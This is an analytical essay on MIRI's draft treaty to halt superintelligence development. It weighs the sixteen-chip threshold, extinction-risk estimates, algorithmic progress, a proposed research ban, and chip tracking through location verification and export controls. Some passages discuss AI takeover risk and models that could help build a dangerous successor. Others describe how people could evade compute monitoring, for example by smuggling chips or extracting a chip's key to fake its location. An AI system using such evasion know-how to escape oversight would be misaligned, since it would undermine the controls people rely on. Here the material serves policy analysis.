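According to MIRI, about 30 models, beginning with GPT-4, had passed 10^25 FLOP of training compute by 2025. The largest took about 5 × 10^26. None of them caused a catastrophe, and MIRI wrote that the leading models of the time were not yet dangerous in the sense that concerned it. Developers using the methods of 2025 had therefore already trained models with far more compute than a thousand hidden chips could supply in a year.

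A reader raised this objection when MIRI presented the draft online. At half their 16-bit speed, the reader calculated, sixteen H100s would need 1,981 years to match the largest training run. That was far longer than any ban would last, and since runs of that size had been safe, the limit seemed too low. The reader suggested allowing a cluster that would take about fifty years to reach the frontier, after making an allowance for algorithms ten times as efficient as the best existing ones:

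5 × 10^26 FLOP ÷ 10 = 5 × 10^25 FLOP

5 × 10^25 FLOP ÷ 50 years = 3.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, or about 64 H100s at half speed

A co-author of the draft replied that the disagreement came mostly from different targets. The reader wanted to keep hidden clusters from reaching 5 × 10^26 FLOP, while the agreement would ban everything above 10^24. The co-author also recommended using 8-bit speeds, which would cut the reader's answer to about 32 chips. Another participant questioned the allowance for better algorithms, noting that algorithms had improved more than tenfold over the previous fifty years. A commenter countered that a cluster of this size would not have enough memory for a frontier training run.

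Both sides calculate correctly but disagree about whether the world should forbid training runs that developers have already carried out safely many times. If training should be banned above 10^24 FLOP, a threshold of 64 chips is too high, because someone with 64 hidden chips could reach that limit in six months. A threshold of sixteen is needlessly strict if the ban should instead start near the 2025 frontier.

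MIRI proposes a threshold this low partly because its researchers imagined the agreement taking effect in one or two years, by which time better algorithms would let developers do more with the same FLOP. They also thought the leading models might be close to some dangerous abilities. AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons, and there were anecdotal reports of AI speeding up AI research. MIRI expects the unacceptable level to lie above the best existing models but does not know how far above, so it would stay below them as a precaution.

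Scher and colleagues find precedents for setting a limit below existing levels. For example, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other powers to scrap dozens of large warships. This shows that states can accept such limits, but it doesn't show that 10^24 FLOP is the right limit.

The safety record of past models is good evidence about the methods used to train them and much weaker evidence about later methods. Because of that record, ignorance alone is a much weaker reason for a very low limit, and the case depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, if negotiations ran about fifteen months over schedule, sixteen chips could by the end of the delay do what 64 could have done at its start.

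### What if catastrophe is unlikely?

Yudkowsky and Soares think that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify a halt, so governments need not be nearly that pessimistic to support one. They point out that societies already take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely, as in the nuclear industry. Bensinger compares the situation to an aeroplane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing, which no parent would let their family board.

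Scher and colleagues support the figure of 10 percent with expert opinion. In a 2023 survey, 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, reject such numbers as a basis for government action and call them "feelings dressed up as numbers". Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids with physical models. They argue that forecasters of extinction by AI have neither comparable past cases nor a tested theory.

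Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is a months-long forecasting tournament held in 2022. The median AI expert there put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median "superforecaster", a person with specialist forecasting skills, put it at 0.38 percent. Participants tried to persuade one another, with money as an incentive, but few changed their minds. We can't use their track records on other questions to determine who is right, because the usual scoring rules give almost no penalty to a forecaster who habitually overestimates the probability of very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it could take a hundred million forecasts to detect this habit.

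They would therefore put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom. They also warn against reasoning like Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however small the chance that God exists. The argument from unequal errors can be abused in the same way, because if the loss is large enough, any probability above zero will justify any restriction.

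Other critics also think the case for catastrophe is weak. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of the book, calls its thesis an extraordinary claim without extraordinary evidence. Kraus (2025) is milder in another review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

Doubt about the estimates does not show that the risk is negligible. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that uncertainty also weakens their own claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees that there is little empirical evidence for the probabilities but recommends additional tools for handling uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The sixteen-chip limit does badly on that test, since it would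 have drawbacks and almost no benefit if superintelligence posed no threat.

At lower probabilities, the value of the limit depends on how much of the risk it would remove. The table below multiplies the probability by the share of the risk removed, then by $10 million per life. Each entry is the most that the limit would be worth to one American.

| Chance of extinction from AI | Limit removes a tenth of the risk | Limit removes a hundredth | Limit removes a thousandth |
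|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| 1% | $10,000 | $1,000 | $100 |
| 0.38% (median superforecaster) | $3,800 | $380 | $38 |
| 0.01% | $100 | $10 | $1 |

Even $38 per person would come to about $13 billion across the United States, so a risk well below 1 percent could still justify a fairly expensive limit. Jones reaches a similar conclusion about spending on AI safety in general. In most of the scenarios in his economic model, it is worth spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year to reduce the risk, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. But these results depend on the money being effective. The share of the risk that would disappear if the limit were sixteen chips instead of a hundred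 or a thousand matters as much as the probability of extinction, but the debate has largely ignored it and nobody has estimated it.

The share could even be negative, if a strict limit made catastrophe more likely. William MacAskill, the philosopher whose criticism of the book prompted Bensinger's reply, worries that a badly implemented halt could let slower developers catch up with the leaders, so that more of them would be racing if development resumed before anyone had solved the safety problem. He puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1 and 40 percent and wants to pursue many partial remedies at once. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that drastic measures against superintelligence could make matters worse. In their follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*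 (2026), they object that keeping dangerous AI out of people's hands relies on a single chokepoint, and they recommend spreading defences across society.

These objections are more fundamental than doubts about probability. If an overly strict limit can also contribute to a catastrophe, the choice is no longer between hampering a few projects and risking extinction. Both errors then carry a small probability of an enormous loss, and determining which expected loss is larger requires evidence about how states and companies would behave.

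MacAskill nevertheless supports monitoring compute, because "society having more options and levers just seems great". Bensinger makes much the same case to people who are unsure about the danger, arguing that governments that monitor chips now will still be able to halt development later if they need to. But this mainly supports monitoring the large clusters where companies train their most advanced models. It would justify a limit of a thousand chips about as well as a limit of sixteen, unless small clusters that escape monitoring at the start become impossible to find later. Scher and colleagues considered bringing the largest data centres under control first and smaller ones later, but warned that the delay could give states more opportunities to hide chips.

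## Would a fixed threshold stay meaningful as AI improves?

Training a model to a given level of ability takes less computation each year because researchers keep finding better designs, data and training methods. This trend, called algorithmic progress, means that a limit of 10^24 FLOP or sixteen chips permits more capable models the longer it stays in place.

Cheaper chips add to the effect. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) reports that training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Such savings let more people train a model of a given ability, and let everyone get a better model for the same money. The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach each new ability first, and others follow.

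Pilz and colleagues suggest that the leaders could use their stronger models to defend against malicious actors with weaker ones. But under a ban on large training runs, defenders would have only the models that existed before the agreement, while anyone training in secret could use each new method.

### How fast the requirement falls

The MIRI draft agreement assumes that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. The figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI. Scher and Thiergart calculate that, at that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024.

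More recent work suggests a faster but very uncertain rate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests. They assumed that models built to the same recipe follow a simple rule:

capability = k × log(training FLOP) + b

Here k measures how much extra computation helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers can reach the same capability with e^(Δb/k) times less computation. Ho and colleagues estimated k at 0.168 and Δb at 0.297, so the computation needed falls about sixfold each year.

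Ho and colleagues had enough data to estimate k for only three families of models, all from Meta's Llama series. Two families imply a fall of fourfold or fivefold a year, and the third implies twentyfold. They are suspicious of the third result but found no strong reason to exclude it. With statistical error included, their estimates range from no progress to fiftyfold a year.

Other sources are no more precise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold, based on a 2024 study. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. The estimates differ partly because researchers count different things. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by the AI company Anthropic that improvements made after the main training run are worth a further threefold a year. Combined with threefold progress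 in the main run, the total would be ninefold a year.

For a treaty, the cause of the progress matters as much as its average speed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that two innovations could account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023. One was replacing the LSTM, an older type of network, with the transformer, the design behind modern language models. The other was finding a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, a discovery associated with the Chinchilla model. Both save more computation in large training runs than in small ones. Much of the measured progress may therefore have come from growing compute budgets, which rose about fourfold a year, rather than from a steady supply of new ideas.

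If that is right, a cap on training would itself slow progress, and owners of small clusters would benefit less than the average rates imply. This is the best reason in this literature to expect a low threshold to lose relevance slowly. But the evidence is partly extrapolated, and Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test whether progress is faster at large scales.

### What happens to the limits

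The time a hundredfold fall would take is easy to calculate:

years = log(100) ÷ log(yearly fall)

If the compute needed to train a model of given ability falls by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^24 in about 4.2 years. To keep the same abilities out of reach of unmonitored owners, the sixteen-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and to fewer than two after two years.

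A treaty might slow the trend. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) assumes, following earlier modelling by Rahman, that algorithms would improve by 50 percent a year under a MIRI-style regime. At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability would take about eleven years to fall a hundredfold. The table compares this with other rates.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Basis | Time for a hundredfold fall | Equivalent of the 16-chip limit after one year | Time until the equivalent is one chip |
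|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Assumed under a treaty | 11 years | 11 chips | 7 years |
| 3-fold | 2024 estimate used by MIRI | 4 years | 5 chips | 2.5 years |
| 6-fold | 2025 central estimate | 2.6 years | 3 chips | 1.5 years |
| 60-fold | Highest estimate cited | 13 months | Less than one chip | 8 months |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a fixed threshold would not stay meaningful through a long halt. Scher and colleagues want their agreement to last for decades if necessary. After twenty years of 50 percent annual progress, a developer could do with 10^24 FLOP what takes about 3 × 10^27 today, more than six times the compute used in the largest training run known by late 2025.

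Progress also affects how long a cheat would want to train, because a very long run is pointless if someone who waits for better methods can overtake it. Parshall uses a formula in which the longest run worth starting gets shorter as algorithms, hardware and budgets improve faster. With Rahman's assumptions for all three, that limit is about two years, roughly the time sixteen H100s would need to reach the amount of training compute that the MIRI draft bans. With threefold algorithmic progress and nothing else changing, the limit is about ten months, so a cheat would do better to hide the chips and wait.

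Falling hardware prices create a different problem, because the sixteen-chip limit is a limit on computing speed. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year. At that rate, hardware as fast as sixteen H100s would cost about $135,000 after five years and $36,000 after ten, down from $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose the limit partly because so few individuals own that much hardware. Cheaper chips would make it apply to more ordinary owners, just as better algorithms gave the agency reason to lower it.

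The MIRI draft lets its agency revise the thresholds, and laws such as the EU AI Act also provide for updates. But a hardware threshold is harder to lower than a training threshold, because a lower chip limit makes existing clusters illegal, while a lower FLOP limit applies to future runs. The agency would also have no register of clusters that had previously been too small to declare.

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* discusses an automatic adjustment, similar to correcting prices for inflation. A law could set a limit such as 10^25 FLOP "at 2023 efficiency", and the actual limit would fall as algorithms improved. There is no agreed method for calculating this adjustment. If regulators used the range from Ho and colleagues, the correction after two years could be anywhere from zero to 2,500-fold.

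### What training FLOP leaves out

Training FLOP would be an imperfect measure of danger even if algorithms stopped improving, because developers can make a model more capable in ways that add little or nothing to the count.

After the main training run, developers can fine-tune the model for particular tasks, teach it to use tools or find better ways of prompting it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that many of these enhancements help as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, and some as much as a twentyfold increase, at far lower cost. With a twentyfold gain, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the most the MIRI draft allows, might perform like one trained with 2 × 10^25. The draft's separate limit on further training may not prevent this, since it permits up to a tenth as much computation as the original run.

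Developers can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. The new model's FLOP count leaves out the computation used to train the stronger model, and Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate of progress for this reason. The EU's count includes computation spent on generating artificial training data, but the MIRI draft defines a training run as computation that adjusts a model's parameters, which seems to leave data generation out. People would still have access to models trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP, and could distill those. Inspectors could forbid distillation in runs above 10^22 FLOP by keeping it off the whitelist of approved methods, but nobody would check smaller runs.

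A finished model can also improve if its user spends more computation on each answer. The user can have it reason at length, or ask the same question many times and choose the best reply. In late 2024, companies began releasing "reasoning" models built for this. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made in September 2024 would have underestimated the next year's progress, probably because of these models. Barnett points out that dangerous amounts of such computation might be practical only on large clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring.

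Some specialised models take very little computation to train. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about 10^20 FLOP, according to Pilz and colleagues. Sixteen H100s could do that in a few hours. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon, and no limit on clusters would stop people from training them.

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), a project involving Oxford University and the OECD, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 specialists in autumn 2024 to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The specialists were most divided over whether some thresholds should use training compute, with an average score of 0.28. They agreed much more firmly that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses an unacceptable risk (1.20).

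Participants moderately supported using compute to select systems for closer study (0.68), but those from private companies leaned slightly against it (−0.17) while the others favoured it (0.79). In a public consultation held alongside the survey, critics objected that developers could game compute thresholds and that they would soon be out of date.

Defenders reply that a threshold is only a first filter, and that regulators would then test what the selected models can do. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that these tests come later than a compute count, cost more and have no agreed standard, so they could not easily replace the threshold.

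This is a good defence of the MIRI draft's middle tier, where officials review each run individually, but a weaker defence of the rest of the draft. Above 10^24 FLOP, the draft bans runs regardless of what the model could do, unless the agency grants an exemption. Clusters of sixteen chips or fewer get no routine inspection, so no later test would catch a dangerous model that the filter missed.

### The proposed ban on research

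Scher and colleagues accept that their limits would stop working if AI kept improving, so they would restrict the research that improves it. Barnett, a co-author of the draft, thinks any halt lasting more than a few months would need some such restrictions.

Scher and colleagues worry more about sudden advances than about steady progress, which would at least give the agency time to adjust. The transformer alone reduced the computation needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. They also fear that a completely different approach to AI might need so little computation that limits on chips would be useless.

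The draft would restrict four kinds of work:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop
- methods of spreading training across many sites or otherwise evading the limits
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal. A division of the agency would classify restricted projects as either prohibited or "controlled", meaning they could continue under monitoring. States could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research.

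Enforcement would focus mostly on people. Each country would have an agency to stay in contact with researchers in neighbouring fields, punish violations and contain forbidden discoveries made by accident. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where former AI specialists worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers could seek asylum abroad.

Scher and colleagues think this could work because the field is small. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

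There are precedents for controlling dangerous knowledge. Under a 1946 American law, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. The courts have not settled whether this is constitutional, because in 1979 the government dropped its case against a publication that planned to describe how a hydrogen bomb works. Scientists have also restricted their own research. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines that ruled out some especially dangerous experiments with DNA.

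Much of the case for governing compute was that chips are easier to control than ideas or people, but the research ban would require governments to control all three. Scher and colleagues themselves call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". They admit that a project with a few researchers and ordinary hardware might escape notice, and that a government could abuse its power to track scientists. Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that states may be no more willing to open classified research programmes than military data centres.

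The scope of the ban would also be hard to define. A cheaper way to train a medical model might work equally well for a general-purpose one, and its inventor might not know this in advance.

The ban would have to stop most algorithmic progress. To keep the total fall in the computation needed below a hundredfold over twenty years, governments would have to hold progress to about 26 percent a year. That is roughly half the rate Rahman assumes under a treaty, and a small fraction of the threefold annual progress MIRI starts from.

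### When permitted models can do the research

The MIRI draft lets people keep running existing models because Scher and colleagues thought this was fairly safe. They wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough that using them would substantially advance superintelligence. They wanted the halt to begin before AI could automate AI research, and warned that monitoring would become harder the longer governments waited.

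That judgement is now out of date, or close to it. As of December 2026, AI does a growing share of the leading laboratories' research. This does not mean that a model can run a research programme without people, and in August 2026 Barnett still described existing systems as safe to run. But Barnett's definition of a "catastrophically dangerous" model includes one that can substantially help to develop a directly harmful successor, which a model could do well before it replaced human researchers entirely.

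The research ban would be the first part of the agreement to weaken. It looks enforceable because there are few skilled researchers. Officials can interview them, and a worried colleague can report a secret project. But a project in which a few people direct many copies of a model needs fewer recruits and has fewer potential whistleblowers, so the scarcity of skilled researchers would matter much less.

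The sixteen-chip limit would also lose much of its justification, since Scher and colleagues based it on how long an illegal training run would take. Barnett notes that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and the weights of the top open models take up about 1,000 gigabytes, so someone could run one of these models without having to declare the cluster. Eight H100s could not hold the full weights, but developers can often compress a model to fit.

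Governments could not solve this by ordering companies to delete their most capable models. Training leaves copies of the weights on many chips, and nobody has found a way to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone.

A regime would therefore have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. Barnett describes two approaches. Inspectors could look for prohibited work, including AI research, or they could check that chips run only approved models. Prohibited work would be hard to spot because code that improves an AI system can look much like any other code. A list of approved models would avoid that problem, but it might exclude the models that people find most useful. If neither approach gave enough assurance, the draft would require owners to switch their chips off, and the public would lose the benefits that Scher and colleagues hoped to preserve.

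Limits on training would still slow automated research, because someone has to test a new method before relying on it. If the most valuable innovations help mainly at large scale, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests, small experiments would miss many of them, but not all. On the MIRI team's assumptions about speed, sixteen H100s could complete nearly 500 training runs of 10^21 FLOP in a year, each too small to need approval. Some improvements, such as better ways of using computation when a model answers a question, might need no training.

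Governments negotiating such an agreement now would need to decide which models people may run before deciding how many chips people may keep unmonitored. Governments could enforce a list of approved models in declared data centres, but not on clusters that nobody inspects. To keep research-capable models off those clusters, they would have to base the hardware threshold on the memory and speed needed to run such a model, and that threshold could be well below sixteen chips.

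## How would new chips be tracked from the factory to the data centre?

A hardware threshold at any level works only if somebody knows where new chips go. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire cites NVIDIA chief executive Jensen Huang's statement that the company would make four to five million AI chips in 2025, about twice as many as the year before. Tracking that many chips is conceivable because nearly all of them pass through a few factories.

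### The route from design to data centre

NVIDIA designs its chips and sends the designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes almost all advanced logic chips, the kind that do the calculating. TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon wafers with machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, then cuts the wafers into small rectangles called dies. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines.

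A die needs very fast memory beside it to be much use for AI. Three companies make this high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC joins the memory to the logic die in a single package, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative to its technique at comparable scale. A manufacturer such as Dell or Super Micro then builds the finished chips into servers, which may pass through a distributor and a reseller before anyone installs them.

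Monitors could divide the work of following a chip like this:

| Stage | Main firms | What a monitor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Design | NVIDIA; Huawei in China | Which designs count as AI chips |
| Lithography machines | ASML | Where each machine goes |
| Logic fabrication | TSMC | Wafers made, for whom, and to which design |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Memory shipped, and to whom |
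| Packaging | TSMC | Finished chips against dies and memory received |
| Server assembly | Dell, Super Micro and others | Serial numbers in each server |
| Sale | Many distributors and resellers | Approval for each transfer |
| Installation | Cloud companies and other owners | Chips that arrive against chips sent |

The early stages are the easiest to monitor because they involve so few companies. Monitors could also cross-check dies against memory, since every finished chip needs both, and anyone who smuggled dies past them would still have to find memory. McGuire cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million AI dies in 2025 but only 200,000 to 300,000 complete chips, because it was short of memory.

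Even so, one of the largest known leaks happened at TSMC itself. According to McGuire, the company illicitly made nearly three million AI dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, although American rules barred Chinese firms from having advanced AI chips made abroad. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* puts the figure at more than two million and describes the use of front companies. The dies came from a known factory through an order that looked like any other, so an inspector who only counted wafers would have found nothing wrong. Catching the leak required identifying the real customer and recognising the design.

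Some dies on every wafer are faulty, so a dishonest manufacturer could report good dies as scrap and keep them. If a factory made a million dies a year and falsely reported 0.1 percent of them as scrap, it would have a thousand undeclared dies. Monitors would therefore have to watch both the testing and the destruction of the rejects.

### What the MIRI draft agreement would require

The MIRI draft would track every new AI chip from fabrication until its installation in a declared facility. Its main rules for this stage are:

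- The agreement's agency must approve transfers of chips.
- Members presume that they will refuse any sale to a country outside the agreement, so a would-be exporter has to justify an exception. Koopmanschap and Barten would apply the same presumption to chipmaking equipment.
- If monitors cannot track what a factory produces, it must stop making AI chips.
- Members may also cap the number of chips made each year.

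If tracking fails, governments can still halt production by closing a few factories, instead of searching the world for the chips those factories made. A production cap is a milder option that would give monitors fewer chips to track and limit how much computing power a state could seize if it left the agreement.

Companies already have some experience of tracking chips in person. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes employees watching a production run at the factory and following the sealed crates to their destination. This method is expensive, open to abuse and hard to extend to millions of chips.

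Koopmanschap and Barten expect these measures to be technically sufficient today. They also think tracking and transfer controls would keep working at lower thresholds, because monitors follow every chip individually. They concede that a lower threshold makes it easier to steal enough chips in transit to reach it, but they see no cluster size at which the approach would stop working.

Tracking could work in principle under a low threshold, but it would leave very little room for error. The MIRI draft covers clusters of 17 or more H100s, and McGuire assumes that NVIDIA would make 6.75 million chips in 2026. To lose fewer than 17 that year, monitors could lose track of at most about one chip in 400,000. With a threshold of a thousand chips, they could lose track of about one in 7,000. The missing chips would matter only if they reached the same owner, which helps the monitors. But newer chips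 are faster than H100s, and NVIDIA sells many of them in racks of 72, so a single missing rack would hold more than four times the sixteen chips allowed.

### Checking where a chip is

Monitors would like to confirm a chip's location after it leaves the factory without sending someone to look at it. The leading method is ping-based location verification, which measures how long a chip takes to answer a message:

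1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip replied, and notes how long the reply took.
4. Servers in other places do the same, and each result limits where the chip can be.

The limit comes from the speed at which signals travel, which is about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre:

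maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip's reply to a server takes two milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometres from the server. Suppose the owner of a chip in Shenzhen claims that it is in Singapore, about 2,600 kilometres to the south. Its replies to a server in Singapore would take at least 26 milliseconds, which would show that the claim is false. The owner could delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make the reply arrive sooner. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* therefore describes the method as much harder to fool than GPS, though less precise.

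Signals take indirect routes and wait at network equipment, so location estimates are rough. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) says they are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for making location checks compulsory, gives a figure of about 50 miles. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that fewer than 500 servers could provide good accuracy around the world.

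For export controls, a location error of 50 miles is usually tolerable, because it still shows which country a chip is in. Enforcing a treaty with a sixteen-chip limit requires knowing which building the chip is in. A circle with a radius of 20 miles covers about twice the area of Greater London, so an owner could move chips from a declared data centre to a warehouse in the same city without the location check detecting it. Inspectors would still have to count the chips or seal them in place.

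*Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 CSET report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compares physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation. It evaluates whether each method is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise explained in an interview with Tavenner that only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria.

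The CSET team then simulated more than ten million scenarios to compare the cost of these two methods. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any of them. The team therefore prefers ping-based checks, with inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up suspicious results. But the simulations concerned export controls, where an American official might have to fly to another country to look at one company's servers. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would already have ongoing access to the data centres, so an extra count would cost much less.

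Feldgoise also told Tavenner that the ping-based method has serious limitations. It would produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but nobody can know how much smuggling it would deter. Voltgrid News points out that the method also cannot show who is using a chip, so it would not detect a customer renting the chip from abroad.

Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* warns that a capable adversary with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its secret key. A computer in Singapore could then use the key to pass the location check for a chip that is actually in Shenzhen. The paper proposes identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead of by a secret key. The prototype recognised chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

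### Export controls as a test

The best available evidence of how chip tracking works in practice comes from American export controls on China, and the record is poor. Smugglers are estimated to have moved more than 450,000 chips in 2024 and 2025, which according to Tavenner was equivalent to one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. Going by Huang's figures, that is about 7 percent of the chips NVIDIA made in those two years. It is also enough for 28,000 clusters of sixteen chips.

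The estimate is very uncertain. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together set a minimum, and researchers use statistical models to guess how much smuggling went undetected. Feldgoise compares the problem to an iceberg, where it matters a lot whether 50 or 90 percent is under water.

The smuggling routes are better understood. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace likely paths into China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) describes how Chinese companies also stockpiled chips before new rules took effect, bought them through subsidiaries and rented computing power from cloud providers.

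In May 2025 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips, and pointed out that one of the company's newest systems weighed nearly two tonnes. But on 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed smuggling was happening (*The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, 2026).

Enforcement has had some successes. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers and AI technology to China, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026). Investigators have also hidden tracking devices in shipments they considered likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters investigation cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

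Feldgoise thinks preventing all smuggling would be impossible, and the realistic aim is to find and break up large rings. This may be enough for export controls, which still slow China down even if some chips get through, but it is not enough for a treaty with a sixteen-chip limit. A smuggling ring too small to interest American investigators could supply several illegal clusters.

Some of the failures have causes that an agreement could remove. American officials have had no register of where chips are, and have to trace them through countries where they have little authority. The MIRI draft would start tracking chips at the factory, before they reach resellers who could lose track of them. It would also deal better with cloud rental, which gets around an export ban because the chip never crosses a border. Under the treaty, the chip would be in a declared facility regardless of who used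 it.

The MIRI draft would also cover slower chips, by counting them towards its limits on a cluster's total speed and memory. The American rules restricted only chips above a certain performance. NVIDIA responded with the H20, a slower chip that complied, and the Chinese company Tencent used H20s to train Hunyuan-Large, one of the strongest open models of late 2024. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory, so a cluster of fourteen would exceed the draft's memory limit.

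### Would the United States require location checks?

Congress may soon make some form of location check compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal illegal diversion. On 8 December 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reported that the act was in the House's annual defence bill and that Congress was on course to pass the new controls within days.

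The Chip Security Act would be a weak foundation for a treaty. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, and the department could choose periodic inspections instead of ping-based checks (Rehman, 2026). In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, objects that owners could move smuggled chips before a scheduled visit. This is a fair point, and nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits for the same reason.

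The chip industry has reportedly given conflicting answers about whether tracking is possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the act, says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

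NVIDIA has since partly confirmed this. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying the identity and location of chips. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, equal to about 2 percent of the number NVIDIA made in 2025 alone. It is software that the customer installs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*, and a rival government would want something harder to tamper with.

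### China's objections

China has already objected to tracking features in American chips. In the summer of 2025 its cyber regulator summoned NVIDIA over what it called "serious security issues" with the H20. According to a report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator said American experts had revealed that NVIDIA's chips could track their own location and be shut down remotely. NVIDIA says its chips should have no backdoors or kill switches.

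Location checks and remote shutdown raise different fears, and a treaty could treat them differently. A location check shows a foreign government where China keeps its computing power, which could help an enemy choose targets. A remote shutdown would let that government switch the computing power off. The Chip Security Act does not require kill switches, as CAIS Action Fund emphasises, but Chinese officials would have to trust that an American chip contained nothing beyond what the law required.

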